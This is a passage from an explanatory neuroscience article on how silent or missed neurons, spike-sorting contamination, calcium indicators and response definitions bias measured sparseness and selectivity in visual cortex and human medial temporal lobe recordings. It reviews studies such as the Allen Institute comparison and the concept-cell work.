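Electrode studies of V1 describe a denser code. Tolhurst, Smyth and Thompson (2009), in *The Sparseness of Neuronal Responses in Ferret Primary Visual Cortex*, flashed natural scenes to anaesthetised ferrets and recorded from 89 neurons. Half responded to more than 25 percent of the images, and only 12 neurons responded to fewer than 5 percent. The median firing rate was 4.1 spikes per second, about four times the average that the energy budget implies for primate cortex. The more recent *Dual-feature selectivity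 enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* concludes from earlier work that responses in the visual cortex are distributed rather than strongly sparse. It describes lifetime sparseness in V1 as moderate, with large differences between neighbouring cells.

Silent neurons can't explain the difference between these studies and the imaging. Tang and colleagues counted only neurons that responded significantly to at least one image, so their denominator also leaves out cells that stayed silent throughout. Including those cells would lower the 0.5 percent further. Silent cells also wouldn't be enough to reduce the ferret figure to the monkey one. If half the neurons respond to more than a quarter of the images, the average neuron responds to at least an eighth of them. Reducing an eighth to 0.5 percent would require 24 silent neurons for each recorded one, far more than any count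 in the cortex suggests.

Much of the gap probably comes from how the studies defined a response. The ferret study counted images that a neuron responded to, while Tang and colleagues counted only those that drove it past half its maximum response. As the exponential neuron shows, the same cell can look dense on one measure and extremely sparse on the other.

Sampling may well account for some of the rest. Tang and colleagues note that neurons in the upper layers of V1 are small and tightly packed, which makes it hard for an extracellular electrode to isolate them for hours. These neurons also tend to fire less than deeper ones, so electrodes probably undersample the layers that the team imaged. To find out how much this matters, researchers would have to apply the same measure to both kinds of recording, with the same images and in the same layer.

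The size of the stimulus affects sparseness too. Vinje and Gallant recorded from V1 in awake macaques and found that neurons became more selective, and the population response sparser, when natural scenes extended beyond the neurons' receptive fields. Images confined to the receptive field will therefore tend to evoke a denser response, whichever neurons are recorded.

One way to avoid these problems is to compare sparseness between conditions using the same method. Berkes and colleagues recorded from 15 ferrets between eye opening and adulthood, and found that sparseness in V1 fell with age. They also found that sparseness rose in three adult rats as anaesthesia deepened. Berkes and colleagues argue that a visual cortex that actively maximised sparseness would show the opposite trends. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes for Natural Images*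 disputes the inference from the ferret data, because some models that learn sparse codes also become less sparse as they learn.

Berkes and colleagues reason that recording multiunit activity lowers all their sparseness values and so doesn't affect the comparison, but this holds only if the bias is the same across conditions. By the formula for silent neurons, if the active fraction of the population fell from a half to a quarter while the recorded activity ratio stayed at 0.5, true sparseness would rise from 0.75 to about 0.88, but the recorded value would not change. Development and anaesthesia could both alter how many neurons fire often enough for an electrode to detect them.

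## How missing neurons change measured responsiveness and selectivity

Many experiments report what share of neurons respond to a stimulus and how selective the responsive ones are. Missing neurons usually make the responsive share look too high, but they can raise or lower measured selectivity.

Suppose that a fraction R of all neurons respond to the stimuli, that a responsive neuron has probability q₁ of ending up in the data, and that an unresponsive one has probability q₂. Then

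measured share = R × q₁ / [R × q₁ + (1 − R) × q₂].

If responsive and unresponsive neurons are equally likely to be in the data, the measured share of responsive neurons is correct on average, however many neurons are missing. But responsive neurons fire extra spikes during the experiment, which makes them easier to find and sort. If 40 percent of neurons respond, and they have a 60 percent chance of being in the data compared with 20 percent for the others, the measured share is 67 percent.

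An experimenter who doesn't know these probabilities can still bound the true share of neurons that respond. If a fraction f of the population is recorded, and a share m of the recorded neurons respond, the true share is at least f × m (if no missing neuron responds) and at most f × m + 1 − f (if every missing neuron responds). In the example, f is 0.36, so the true share lies between 24 and 88 percent.

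Coen-Cagli, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2017) used the lower limit in *A method to estimate the number of neurons supporting visual orientation discrimination* to estimate how many neurons in macaque V1 help the animal judge the orientation of a small image. Anatomy suggested that the image activates about 360,000 neurons in the relevant layers. In single-electrode recordings, 75 percent of neurons were sharply tuned to orientation, which gives 270,000. Coen-Cagli and colleagues then multiplied by 0.55 to allow for silent neurons, because an imaging study of rodents had found that 55 percent of neurons responded to at least one visual stimulus. That left about 150,000.

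They call this a loose lower bound, and it probably is too low. The other 45 percent were unresponsive but not necessarily silent. Many of them may have fired, in which case an electrode could have detected them and the 75 percent would already account for them.

### The same stimuli with two recording methods

The Allen Institute's recordings allow a more direct test, because its researchers showed the same stimuli to mice in electrode and calcium imaging experiments. Siegle and colleagues compared 11,030 units from 52 mice with 41,578 imaged neurons from 170 mice, in five areas of the visual cortex. They kept only excitatory cells, identified by broad spikes in the electrode data and by genetic labelling in the imaging data. The mice were awake, with their heads held still, and could run on a disc while watching moving gratings, stationary gratings, photographs and film clips.

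The moving gratings were striped patterns that drifted in eight directions at five speeds. Each of the 40 combinations appeared 15 times, for two seconds each time. In the electrode data, response size was the number of spikes during those two seconds. In the imaging data, software marked each sudden rise in fluorescence as an event, and response size was the sum of the event sizes.

The test for responsiveness was then the same for both methods:

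1. Find the neuron's preferred grating, the one with the largest average response.
2. Measure the neuron's activity in 1,000 randomly chosen two-second intervals while the screen was grey.
3. Count a trial as a response if it exceeds 95 percent of those intervals.
4. Call the neuron responsive if more than 25 percent of the trials with its preferred grating count as responses.

With 15 trials, a neuron needs at least four responses. A neuron that the gratings don't affect should pass step 3 on up to one trial in twenty, so its chance of four or more "responses" to any particular grating is about 0.5 percent. But the test uses whichever of the 40 gratings has the largest average, so if trials are independent, up to about 20 percent of unaffected neurons could pass the test.

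For responsive neurons, Siegle and colleagues also measured selectivity, mainly as lifetime sparseness, and preferences, such as preferred speed or direction. They compared the two methods using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

Preferences were similar in the two data sets, but a larger share of neurons responded in the electrode data for every area and every type of stimulus. Responsive neurons were more selective in the imaging data.

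Differences between the experiments explained little of this. The electrode data contained more neurons from layer 5 of the cortex, and the mice in those experiments ran more, but matching the samples on layer or running made almost no difference. The calcium indicator might also have changed how neurons respond, so Siegle and colleagues made electrode recordings in mice that carried it. The share of responsive neurons was no lower in those mice than in mice without it.

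### Why imaging shows sharper selectivity

Much of the difference in selectivity between electrode recordings and calcium imaging comes from the calcium indicator. Suppose a neuron fires four spikes within a quarter of a second on one trial and four spikes spread over two seconds on another. An electrode records four spikes both times. The indicator brightens far more for the burst, and the isolated spikes may be indistinguishable from noise.

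The indicator exaggerates the difference between a neuron's best response and its weaker ones. A neuron that fires 8, 4, 4, 2 and 2 spikes to five gratings has a lifetime sparseness of 0.29. Squaring the responses, as a crude imitation of the indicator, gives 64, 16, 16, 4 and 4 and raises the sparseness to 0.67. The preferred grating stays the same, which helps explain why the two methods agreed about preferences.

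Siegle and colleagues tested this explanation with a more realistic model of the indicator. They converted each unit's spikes into a simulated fluorescence signal and analysed it with the same software as the real imaging data. Measured selectivity rose for nearly every neuron. For moving gratings, the average distance between the electrode and imaging distributions of lifetime sparseness fell from 0.41 to 0.14. Random subsamples of the imaging data differed by only 0.064, so the conversion did not remove the whole gap. The remaining gap was larger for the other stimuli.

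The conversion hardly affected responsiveness. About 8 percent of neurons switched between responsive and unresponsive, in roughly equal numbers each way. Siegle and colleagues had expected a drop because, in calibration recordings that combined imaging with cell-attached recording, the indicator showed no detectable event in about 75 percent of the 100-millisecond periods that contained spikes. But most responsive units still passed the test after conversion, which suggests that the electrodes and the microscope were sampling different neurons.

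However, the simulation could include only neurons that had fired enough to be identified as units. Neurons that fire less often may produce more isolated spikes, and the indicator might hide a larger share of their responses. The result therefore doesn't rule out some loss of responsiveness among the neurons that electrodes miss.

The choice of event-detection software also matters. Siegle and colleagues tried a second program, which produced false events in 21 percent of 100-millisecond periods in the calibration data, compared with 8 percent for the first. False events always add to the response, so they accumulate over many trials instead of cancelling out. One neuron's orientation selectivity fell from 0.91 to 0.45, and the imaged neurons as a group became less selective than the electrode units. Ignoring small events raised selectivity again, but no single cut-off made both selectivity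 and responsiveness match the electrode data.

### Do electrodes miss the unresponsive neurons?

If electrodes mainly record active neurons, their data should be compared with the most active imaged neurons. Siegle and colleagues therefore removed the least active imaged neurons, a few at a time. The fraction of responsive neurons among the rest rose, and it came closest to the electrode data after they removed 61 to 93 percent of the imaged neurons, depending on the brain area. More active neurons were more likely to be responsive, which must be true if the electrodes' bias toward active neurons explains the difference between the two methods.

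The fractions of neurons kept are plausible for some areas but not all. The earlier density estimate suggests that the probes found between about a fifth and a half of the excitatory neurons within reach. The best match in V1 kept 39 percent of the imaged neurons, which is within that range, but two of the higher visual areas required keeping only 14 and 7 percent. The probes would have to miss more quiet neurons in those areas than the density estimate suggests, so something else probably raised the share of responsive neurons as well.

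Removing inactive neurons also widened the difference in selectivity, because the most active imaged neurons were more selective than the rest. The units recorded by electrodes looked less selective than the average imaged neuron. They should have looked more selective if electrodes just recorded the most active part of the imaged population, so activity alone can't explain both differences.

### Spikes from neighbouring cells

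Contamination, in which a unit includes some spikes from neighbouring cells, can make the unit seem both more responsive and less selective. A full merger had a similar effect in the invented example, where one unit seemed to respond to two sounds.

An unresponsive neuron can pass the Allen test if the spike sorter assigns it a small share of a neighbour's spikes. Suppose the neuron fires 2 spikes per second whatever is on the screen, or four on average in a two-second trial. A neighbour fires 20 spikes per second during one grating and is otherwise silent, and the sorter assigns a tenth of its spikes to the unresponsive neuron's unit. The unit then averages eight spikes on trials with that grating. If spikes occur at random, about 41 percent of those trials have more spikes than 95 percent of the grey-screen intervals, well above the 25 percent of trials the test requires. The experimenter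 would record the unit as responsive and preferring the neighbour's grating.

Siegle and colleagues think responses are especially prone to this kind of error. Neurons often fire in bursts when they respond, and spikes change size during a burst, which makes them harder to assign to the right cell.

The usual check for contamination counts violations of the refractory period. Vincent and Economo (2024), in *Assessing Cross-Contamination in Spike-Sorted Electrophysiology Data*, worked out what this count implies. If a single neighbour contaminates the unit and all firing rates are steady,

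FDR = ½ × [1 − √(1 − 2v / (τ × F))],

where FDR, the false discovery rate, is the share of the unit's spikes that come from the neighbour, v is the number of violations divided by the number of spikes, τ is the refractory period and F is the unit's firing rate. They used a refractory period of 2.5 milliseconds. A violation rate of 0.5 percent, which many researchers would accept, then implies that about 5 percent of the spikes are foreign if the unit fires 20 times per second, but 50 percent if it fires 4 times per second. At low rates, most foreign spikes land far from any other spike and cause no violation.

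Vincent and Economo applied a more general version of the formula to 12 public data sets from mice. The median share of foreign spikes in each data set ranged from 3.1 to 50 percent and averaged about 13 percent. They caution that these figures do not rank the methods, because some laboratories may have removed poor units before publishing their data while others shared everything. Estimates for single units are also unreliable, because a good estimate for a unit that fires once or twice per second takes hundreds of minutes of recording.

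When Siegle and colleagues kept only the units with no detectable violations, the simulated fluorescence data matched the real imaging data better on both responsiveness and selectivity. This supports contamination as a cause of both differences.

It is not conclusive, because the rule is also more likely to keep slow units. By the same reasoning, a unit with 30 percent foreign spikes should produce about 280 violations in a three-hour session if it fires 5 spikes per second, but only about 0.1 if it fires 0.1 spikes per second. The rule would remove the faster unit and almost always keep the slower one. Part of the improvement in responsiveness may therefore come from removing faster units, whether or not their foreign spikes had affected the results. Some slow units that passed were probably contaminated too, which could help explain why a difference in selectivity remained.

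### How the recording method changed a classification

These biases can also change conclusions about what a brain area does. In an earlier study of the imaging data, Allen researchers grouped neurons by how reliably they responded to each of the four types of stimulus. About 10 percent responded reliably to all four, while the largest class responded reliably to none. This suggested that many neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to more complicated visual features or to something nonvisual.

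Siegle and colleagues repeated the analysis on the electrode data. For each unit, they calculated the percentage of trials that counted as responses to its preferred stimulus of each type, and an algorithm grouped units with similar percentages into clusters. They then assigned each cluster to a class according to the stimulus types for which its average exceeded 25 percent. This time the largest class, with about 40 percent of units, responded to all four types, and the class that responded to none was empty. A laboratory with only the electrode data would have had no reason to look for neurons that don't respond to the standard stimuli.

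The labels depend on a cluster's average, so a cluster can count as responsive even if some of its members are not. The empty class therefore doesn't mean that every unit responded to something.

Raising the threshold for the electrode data from 25 to 40 percent made the two sets of classes very similar. Siegle and colleagues chose 40 percent because it gave the closest match, so the agreement is not independent evidence that the threshold is right. But this single change improved the match for many classes at once, which suggests that the two methods found a similar pattern of preferences among the four types of stimulus.

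The adjustment moves recorded units with fairly unreliable responses into the unresponsive class, where they take the place of quiet neurons that the electrodes never detected. The class sizes can then agree even though the classes contain different neurons. A study of what unresponsive neurons do would still need to record the quiet ones.

### Selectivity can shift in either direction

The Allen comparison shows why missing neurons don't bias selectivity in a predictable way. Selecting the most active imaged neurons raised average selectivity, while contamination lowered it in the electrode data. The effect of selection depends on how activity relates to selectivity in the population and on which aspect of activity determines whether a neuron is in the sample.

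Zhivago and Arun (2016), in *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*, found no clear relationship between selectivity and peak firing rate. They recorded from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, and tested each neuron with 116 images. The images were eight silhouettes, such as a camel and a jug, and morphed, resized, moved or rotated versions of them. Neurons that responded to only a few silhouettes also tended to be sensitive to small changes in them. But the correlation between a neuron's sparseness and its highest firing rate was 0.14, which was not statistically significant.

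With 99 neurons, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.06 and 0.33, so a modest positive relationship remains possible. The study also can't show whether the relationship differs among neurons outside the sample. Zhivago and Arun lowered a probe until at least one channel showed visual responses, isolated 366 units, and analysed 99 that responded to several kinds of image change.

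Even if selectivity is unrelated to peak rate, a recording can be biased against selective neurons, because spike sorting needs a minimum number of spikes to identify a neuron. Of two neurons with the same peak rate, the more selective one fires fewer spikes overall, so it is more likely to be missed.

In *An Unexpected Dependence of Cortical Depth in Shaping Neural Responsiveness and Selectivity*, O'Herron, Levy and colleagues (2020) used calcium imaging in mouse V1 and found that neurons with stronger responses were more selective for orientation and direction. An experimenter who kept only strong responders would therefore overestimate selectivity. But from layer 2 to layer 4, the share of responsive neurons nearly doubled and response strength doubled, while orientation selectivity decreased with depth. Recording from a deeper, more responsive layer would therefore tend to lower the estimate.

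Some of the selectivity lost when recordings miss quiet neurons may be due to chance. Suppose a neuron produces only four spikes during the 600 presentations of moving gratings, each by chance during a different grating. Its lifetime sparseness is 0.92, although its spikes are unrelated to the stimuli. A test for responsiveness should remove most such neurons, but a weak test may let some through.

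Mesa, Waters and de Vries (2021), in *The Effect of Inclusion Criteria on the Functional Properties Reported*, found this problem in the Allen imaging data. They measured direction selectivity as

DSI = (P − O) / (P + O),

where P is the average response to the preferred direction and O is the response to the opposite one. If O happens to be zero, the index is 1, the highest value for non-negative responses, even if P comes from one small event on one trial. Many of the noisiest neurons had values close to 1. Mesa and colleagues then used half of the trials to choose the preferred direction and the other half to measure the response. The noisiest neurons now scored much lower, though average selectivity still depended on how many neurons the analysis included.

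### What counts as unresponsive

Mesa and colleagues also showed how much the share of neurons counted as responsive depends on the definition of a response. Five imaging studies of the upper layers of the mouse visual cortex had used different rules to choose neurons and had disagreed about how the visual areas differ. Mesa and colleagues applied all five rules to the same 16,923 neurons. A version of one rule, which required only a brief rise in fluorescence above a low threshold, kept 95 percent of the neurons. A statistical comparison with blank trials kept 30 percent. The strictest rule, which required a rise well above both baseline noise and a fixed minimum on half the trials, kept 6 percent.

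The choice of rule for including neurons also changed some conclusions about preferences, although Siegle and colleagues found similar preferences with both recording methods. When Mesa and colleagues analysed the tenth of neurons with the most reliable responses, two of the higher visual areas preferred gratings of different speeds. The difference disappeared when they included every neuron.

Under different definitions of responsiveness, imaging can even give a higher responsive share than electrodes. In *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex*, 1,689 of 2,120 imaged neurons (80 percent) responded to at least one moving grating, compared with 72 of 114 electrode units (63 percent). The samples came from different mice, the imaging covered only the upper layers, and the electrode units included small multiunit clusters. Responsive shares from different experiments therefore aren't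 directly comparable, and this result doesn't contradict the matched Allen comparison.

A neuron can also carry information without a clear change in its firing rate. In *Spike-timing-dependent ensemble encoding by non-classically responsive cortical neurons*, Insanally, Carcea and colleagues (2019) trained 15 rats to poke their noses into a port after a target tone but not after six other tones. They recorded 177 neurons with tetrodes in the auditory cortex and a frontal area called FR2. For 107 of them (60 percent), the firing rate neither changed in response to the tones nor ramped up or down before the rat acted.

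The test for tone responses counted spikes in 100-millisecond windows. It classified a neuron as unresponsive if its average count reliably stayed within 0.1 spikes of the count before the tone. A neuron that fires 10 spikes per second could therefore change its rate by only 10 percent and still be classified as unresponsive, while one that fires once per second could nearly double its rate.

Insanally and colleagues then estimated how common each length of interval between spikes was in target trials and in non-target trials. To decode a new trial, a program started with even odds and updated them after each interval using Bayes' rule. For example, if intervals of about 70 milliseconds make up 12 percent of intervals in target trials and 10 percent in non-target trials, one such interval raises the probability of a target from 50 to 54.5 percent. Small differences like this can add up over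 a trial.

In one neuron from the auditory cortex, intervals of 50 to 100 milliseconds between spikes indicated the target tone, while shorter and longer intervals indicated another tone. A mixture of short and long intervals can have the same average firing rate as a run of medium ones, so a test based on average rates could miss the difference.

The table gives the number of neurons whose intervals carried significant information about the type of tone or about the rat's choice.

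| Area | Clear change in firing rate? | Neurons | Information about the tone | Information about the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory cortex | Yes | 39 | 19 | 21 |
| Auditory cortex | No | 64 | 18 | 21 |
| FR2 | Yes | 31 | 20 | 22 |
| FR2 | No | 43 | 10 | 11 |

The table shows that of the 107 neurons without a clear change in rate, 28 (26 percent) carried information about the tone and 32 (30 percent) about the choice. At a 5 percent significance level, chance alone would produce about 5 in each case, so an analysis that discards these neurons loses information. The rate test is still useful, because neurons with a clear change in rate were about twice as likely to be informative.

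The evidence that timing specifically matters is stronger in the auditory cortex, where the program decoded neurons that had no rate response significantly better than a conventional decoder based on firing rates did. In FR2, its advantage for these neurons was not significant.

Insanally and colleagues also reanalysed another laboratory's recordings, in which rats switched between two rules for responding to sounds. Neurons whose firing rate before the sounds was similar under both rules carried more information about the current rule than neurons whose rate differed. In the original task, groups of neurons predicted the rats' mistakes better when they included more neurons without a rate response. These results show that the information is present and related to behaviour, but not that the rest of the brain uses the intervals to get it.

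Whether a neuron responds may also change with experience. *Dynamic gating of perceptual flexibility by non-classically responsive cortical neurons* reports that these neurons were preferentially recruited in the mouse auditory cortex during learning. An experimenter who recorded only from fully trained animals could miss this recruitment.

None of this is evidence about silent neurons, because Insanally and colleagues included only neurons that fired more than three spikes per trial on at least 80 percent of trials, so that they had enough intervals to analyse. The press release from NYU Langone, the medical centre where much of the team worked, still calls the cells "silent-type" neurons and describes them as among the least active. *Contributions of cortical neuron firing patterns, synaptic connectivity, and plasticity* uses the more accurate term "weakly rate-modulated", which means that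 their firing rate changes little, not that they rarely fire.

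## Highly selective neurons in the human medial temporal lobe

The best-known selective neurons are in the human medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain that includes the hippocampus and amygdala and is important for memory. When drugs don't control a patient's epilepsy, surgeons sometimes implant electrodes for seven to ten days to find where the seizures start. Doctors choose the recording sites for medical reasons. Researchers then choose pictures to show the patient on a laptop and record spikes through fine wires at the electrode tips.

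### Neurons for people and places

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, found units that responded to very different pictures of the same person or building. One unit in the hippocampus responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own. It did not respond significantly to the other 80 pictures, including some of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. In another patient, a unit responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. Quian Quiroga, in *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, calls such neurons concept cells.

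The experimenters searched for these neurons in two stages. In a screening session, patients saw an average of 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, some of which the experimenters had chosen after interviewing the patient. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time. The experimenters then identified the pictures that met the criterion for a response in at least one unit. In a testing session soon afterwards, they showed three to eight different views of the subject of each of these pictures. If too few pictures met the criterion, they used the ones with the strongest responses.

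A unit counted as responding to a picture if, between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared, it fired at least two spikes and its spiking exceeded its baseline average by five standard deviations. In the testing sessions, 132 of 993 units responded to at least one picture, and on average they responded to only 2.8 percent of the pictures. The responses of 51 of these units separated pictures of one person, building, animal or object from the other pictures better than they separated any of 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures. Eight of the 51 responded to two different people or things. Eight of the 132 units also responded to a person's written name.

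Screening is a sensible way to test whether a response carries over to new views, since a half-hour session allows only about 90 pictures. But the testing sessions use pictures that the experimenters already expected to evoke a response, so their results can't show how often a neuron responds to an arbitrary picture.

The Aniston unit also shows how easily such a neuron could be missed. It averaged 0.02 spikes in the 0.7 seconds before a picture, or about 50 in half an hour. The seven Aniston pictures, shown six times each, added about 200 spikes. Without those pictures, a rule that requires 100 spikes would have removed the unit from the data.

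### What a hundred pictures can show

A neuron that responds to one of about 100 pictures may respond to many other things. Suppose a patient recognises 10,000 things and a neuron responds to 50 of them. With 94 random pictures, the neuron has a 62 percent chance of responding to none. If it responds to any, there is a 78 percent chance that it responds to exactly one, in which case it will look like a neuron for that one thing.

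Showing more pictures would help, but patients have limited time. A neuron that responds to one thing in 200 still has a 5 percent chance of responding to none of 600 pictures. At 94 pictures per half hour, showing 600 would take more than three hours, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that recording conditions sometimes change within a few hours.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues found that some units responded to more than one thing, and they argue that they would hardly have found effective pictures so quickly if each neuron responded to only one. Screening data that Mormann and colleagues published in 2008 support this argument. If each neuron responded to one of 10,000 equally common things, 94 pictures would drive fewer than 1 percent of neurons, but in those data an average of 97 pictures drove 15 percent of hippocampal units. Part of this difference could come from the choice of familiar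 pictures, if more neurons respond to familiar people, and from units that combine signals from several neurons.

### A single response share for all neurons

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, tried to estimate what share of all stimuli a neuron responds to. They call this share sparseness (*a*), although a smaller value means a sparser code. For neurons that are either fully on or fully off, it equals the activity ratio introduced earlier.

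If a neuron has response share a and its responses to different pictures are independent, the chance that it responds to s of S pictures is

P(s) = [S! / (s! (S − s)!)] × aˢ × (1 − a)^(S − s).

Waydo and colleagues treated every value of *a*, the share of pictures a neuron responds to, as equally likely between 0 and 1, then used Bayes' rule to update these probabilities with the data. After *s* responses to *S* pictures, the average estimate of *a* for one neuron is (*s* + 1)/(*S* + 2). One response to 100 pictures gives about 2 percent, and no responses gives about 1 percent. The estimate for an unresponsive neuron comes almost entirely from the starting assumption, since a neuron that responds to 0.1 percent of pictures and one that responds to 0.01 percent would both probably respond to none of the 100.

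Waydo and colleagues combined all the units in a session. For each possible value of a, they calculated the probability that a given number of units would respond to at least one picture and that a given number of pictures would drive at least one unit. This calculation assumes that neurons respond independently and all have the same a.

Waydo and colleagues applied the method to 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. With a threshold of five standard deviations, the average estimate of *a*, the share of objects a neuron responds to, was 0.54 percent, and the most likely value was 0.23 percent. A threshold of three standard deviations raised these to 1.2 and 0.70 percent. The team concluded that *a* probably lies between 0.2 and 1 percent. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, a share of 0.54 percent means each neuron responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them. With about a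 billion neurons in the medial temporal lobes, a typical picture would activate around 5 million.

The model does not fit its own data very well. For an average session with 42 units and 88 pictures, a share of 0.54 percent predicts that 15.9 units will respond to 17.9 pictures. In the recorded sessions, an average of 7.9 units responded to 16.4 pictures. Waydo and colleagues call this good agreement, but only about half the expected number of units responded, while the number of pictures that drew responses was close to the prediction. The responses were concentrated in fewer neurons than the model predicts if every neuron has the same *a*.

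If there were nine silent cells for each recorded neuron, the estimate would fall to an average of 0.054 percent of stimuli, or about 5 to 16 objects per neuron. But that average wouldn't describe any actual neuron, because the recorded ones would still respond to 0.54 percent of stimuli and the silent ones to none.

Waydo and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound, partly because of silent cells and partly because familiar pictures may drive more neurons than unfamiliar ones. They cite 120 to 140 neurons within reach of a tetrode in the rat hippocampus, compared with one to five units per electrode in their own recordings. Spike sorting could account for much of that gap, as the earlier count showed. The estimate could also be too low, because some recorded neurons may have nothing to do with recognising objects. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive units,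 the estimate rose from 0.54 to 0.9 percent.

### Two populations of neurons

Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, object to the assumption that all neurons have the same response share, a. They argue that a "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds to only one person or thing, needs input from other neurons that represent what the eyes see, and that these must use a distributed code because there are far too many possible sights for each to have its own neuron. A region could contain both kinds of neuron, with very different response shares, and a model with a single a would then give an intermediate value that describes neither.

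Collins and Jin fitted a two-population model to the 2005 results, treating the 993 units as about 2,000 neurons because many units mixed several cells. In their fit, about 5 percent of neurons respond to 4 percent of pictures, while the other 95 percent respond to about 0.02 percent. The evidence for the second group is that they count 51 neurons with exactly one response, when the broadly responsive group should have produced about 8.

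That count appears to be a mistake. In the 2005 paper, 51 is the number of units that responded consistently to different views of the same subject during the testing sessions, not the number that responded to a single picture during screening. Collins and Jin themselves warn against using the testing sessions for this purpose. If screening finds one neuron each for Pitt, Aniston and Berry, and the testing session then shows equal numbers of pictures of these three people, each neuron will respond to a third of the pictures, however rarely it responds in ordinary life. Even with the right count, the fit would not test the model, because the model has three adjustable parameters and Collins and Jin fitted it to three numbers.

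Their larger claim also depends on silent cells. They estimate that there are about 30 neurons within reach of the electrodes for each one detected, and they treat the missing ones as grandmother cells for things the patients didn't see. The model can then represent 100,000 or more categories, enough for each neuron to have its own. Without the missing cells, it represents about 4,200. The factor of 30 is right only if the sorter overlooked almost no active neurons. And if some of the missing cells never respond to anything, they add no categories.

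Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, tested the idea better. They used the 2008 screening data, which include the number of units that responded to no pictures, one picture, two pictures and so on. They compared a model in which all neurons share the same *a*, a model in which some neurons share an *a* and the rest never respond, and a model with two active groups. The table gives the results for 1,194 hippocampal units, with expected numbers calculated from the fitted values.

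| Pictures that drove the unit | Units observed | One shared a | One active group, one unresponsive | Two active groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,014 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 234 | 90 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 57 | 23 |
| 3 or more | 32 | 3 | 33 | 33 |

A model in which every unit responds to the same fraction of pictures predicts far too many units with one response and almost none with three or more. A model with two groups of active units fits well. In this fit, 6 percent of hippocampal units respond to 2.6 percent of pictures, and the other 94 percent respond to 0.1 percent. The 175 responsive units responded to 1.8 percent of pictures on average, so reporting only those units would overstate the fraction of pictures a typical unit responds to by a factor of about 18.

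Many units contain more than one neuron, which makes the estimated response shares too high. When Magyar and Collins assumed that 34 percent of units were single neurons and the rest were pairs, the larger group grew to 96 percent of hippocampal neurons and its response share fell to 0.06 percent. Nearly all of these neurons fired enough for spike sorting to detect them, so "unresponsive" describes them better than Magyar and Collins's term, "almost silent".

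The model also fits the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input. It fits the amygdala less well, and it fits badly in the parahippocampal cortex, a neighbouring area involved in recognising scenes. Magyar and Collins measure the mismatch with a chi-squared statistic, which should be around 2 if the model is right. It is 2.3 in the hippocampus and 3.7 in the entorhinal cortex, but 14.3 in the amygdala and 20 in the parahippocampal cortex.

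The data don't require two separate groups either. Suppose that neurons' expected numbers of responses follow a gamma distribution, a continuous distribution that Levenstein and Okun fitted to firing rates. With its two parameters set to match the average number of responses and the number of unresponsive units, it predicts 107 hippocampal units with one response, 37 with two and 31 with three or more, close to the observed 113, 30 and 32. Its chi-squared value is about 1.8 in the hippocampus, 9.5 in the entorhinal cortex, 4.9 in the amygdala and 5.4 in the parahippocampal cortex. The two-group model fits better in the entorhinal cortex, but the gamma distribution fits much better in the two areas where the two-group model fits poorly, and it has one fewer parameter.

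Magyar and Collins acknowledge that the data can't separate groups with similar response shares, and that the figure for the larger group is an average over neurons that may differ. They also note that the groups may depend on the pictures. A neuron that rarely responds to film stars might respond often to music. Their more general conclusion, that a few neurons respond to several percent of pictures and most respond far more rarely, is better supported than the division into two groups. With the gamma distribution, the median hippocampal unit would respond to only about one picture in 5,000.

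If there are K neurons for each one detected, and the silent, undetected ones belong to the larger group, counting them lowers that group's response share by a factor of about K. The smaller group becomes a smaller fraction of all neurons, but its response share hardly changes, because neurons that respond to several pictures are probably in the data already.

Even a very low response share doesn't imply one concept per neuron. Magyar and Collins relate the two by

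a = (concepts active at once × concepts per neuron) / (all concepts stored).

If a person stores a million concepts, including individual memories, and *a* is 0.06 percent, their product is 600. If a picture brings 20 related concepts to mind, each neuron would help represent about 30 concepts. Magyar and Collins therefore consider their estimate much too high for a strictly local code. However, the total of a million is a rough guess, and silent cells could reduce *a* further.

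### A study with less repetition

Valdez, Papesh and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Representation of Visual Objects by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, reached a very different result. They recorded 432 well-isolated neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala while patients identified objects in a single viewing session. On average, the neurons encoded 26 percent of the objects. In the hippocampus, 28 percent of neurons encoded several objects and 18 percent encoded only one, compared with 30 and 19 percent in the amygdala.

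According to Medical Xpress' *Visual objects are represented by a distributed network in the human brain* (2015), the patients saw four versions of each concept, six times each. Only one of 1,532 recorded neurons behaved like the grandmother cells of earlier studies. Papesh and colleagues suggest that repetition explains the difference. Patients in earlier studies saw some pictures up to 50 times and, in the researchers' view, formed memories of those particular pictures, which made neurons more selective.

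Repetition is probably not the main reason. In the 2005 screening sessions, each picture also appeared six times, yet responsive units already responded to only 3.1 percent of pictures, a share that did not differ significantly in the testing sessions. Some patients took part in more than one round of screening and testing, so they may have seen some pictures before, but their neurons did not clearly become more selective between the two stages.

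The definition of a response is a more likely reason. The five-standard-deviation rule counts only large increases in firing, and it is particularly strict for neurons with a high baseline. If a neuron fires at random and averages 3.5 spikes in a 0.7-second window, the standard deviation is about 1.9, so it must fire about 13 spikes to count as responsive. A doubled firing rate would not count. Valdez and colleagues' result reflects changes in firing rate across many neurons, and those changes can be much smaller. A neuron that fires slightly more for people than for landmarks could appear to encode about half of the objects.

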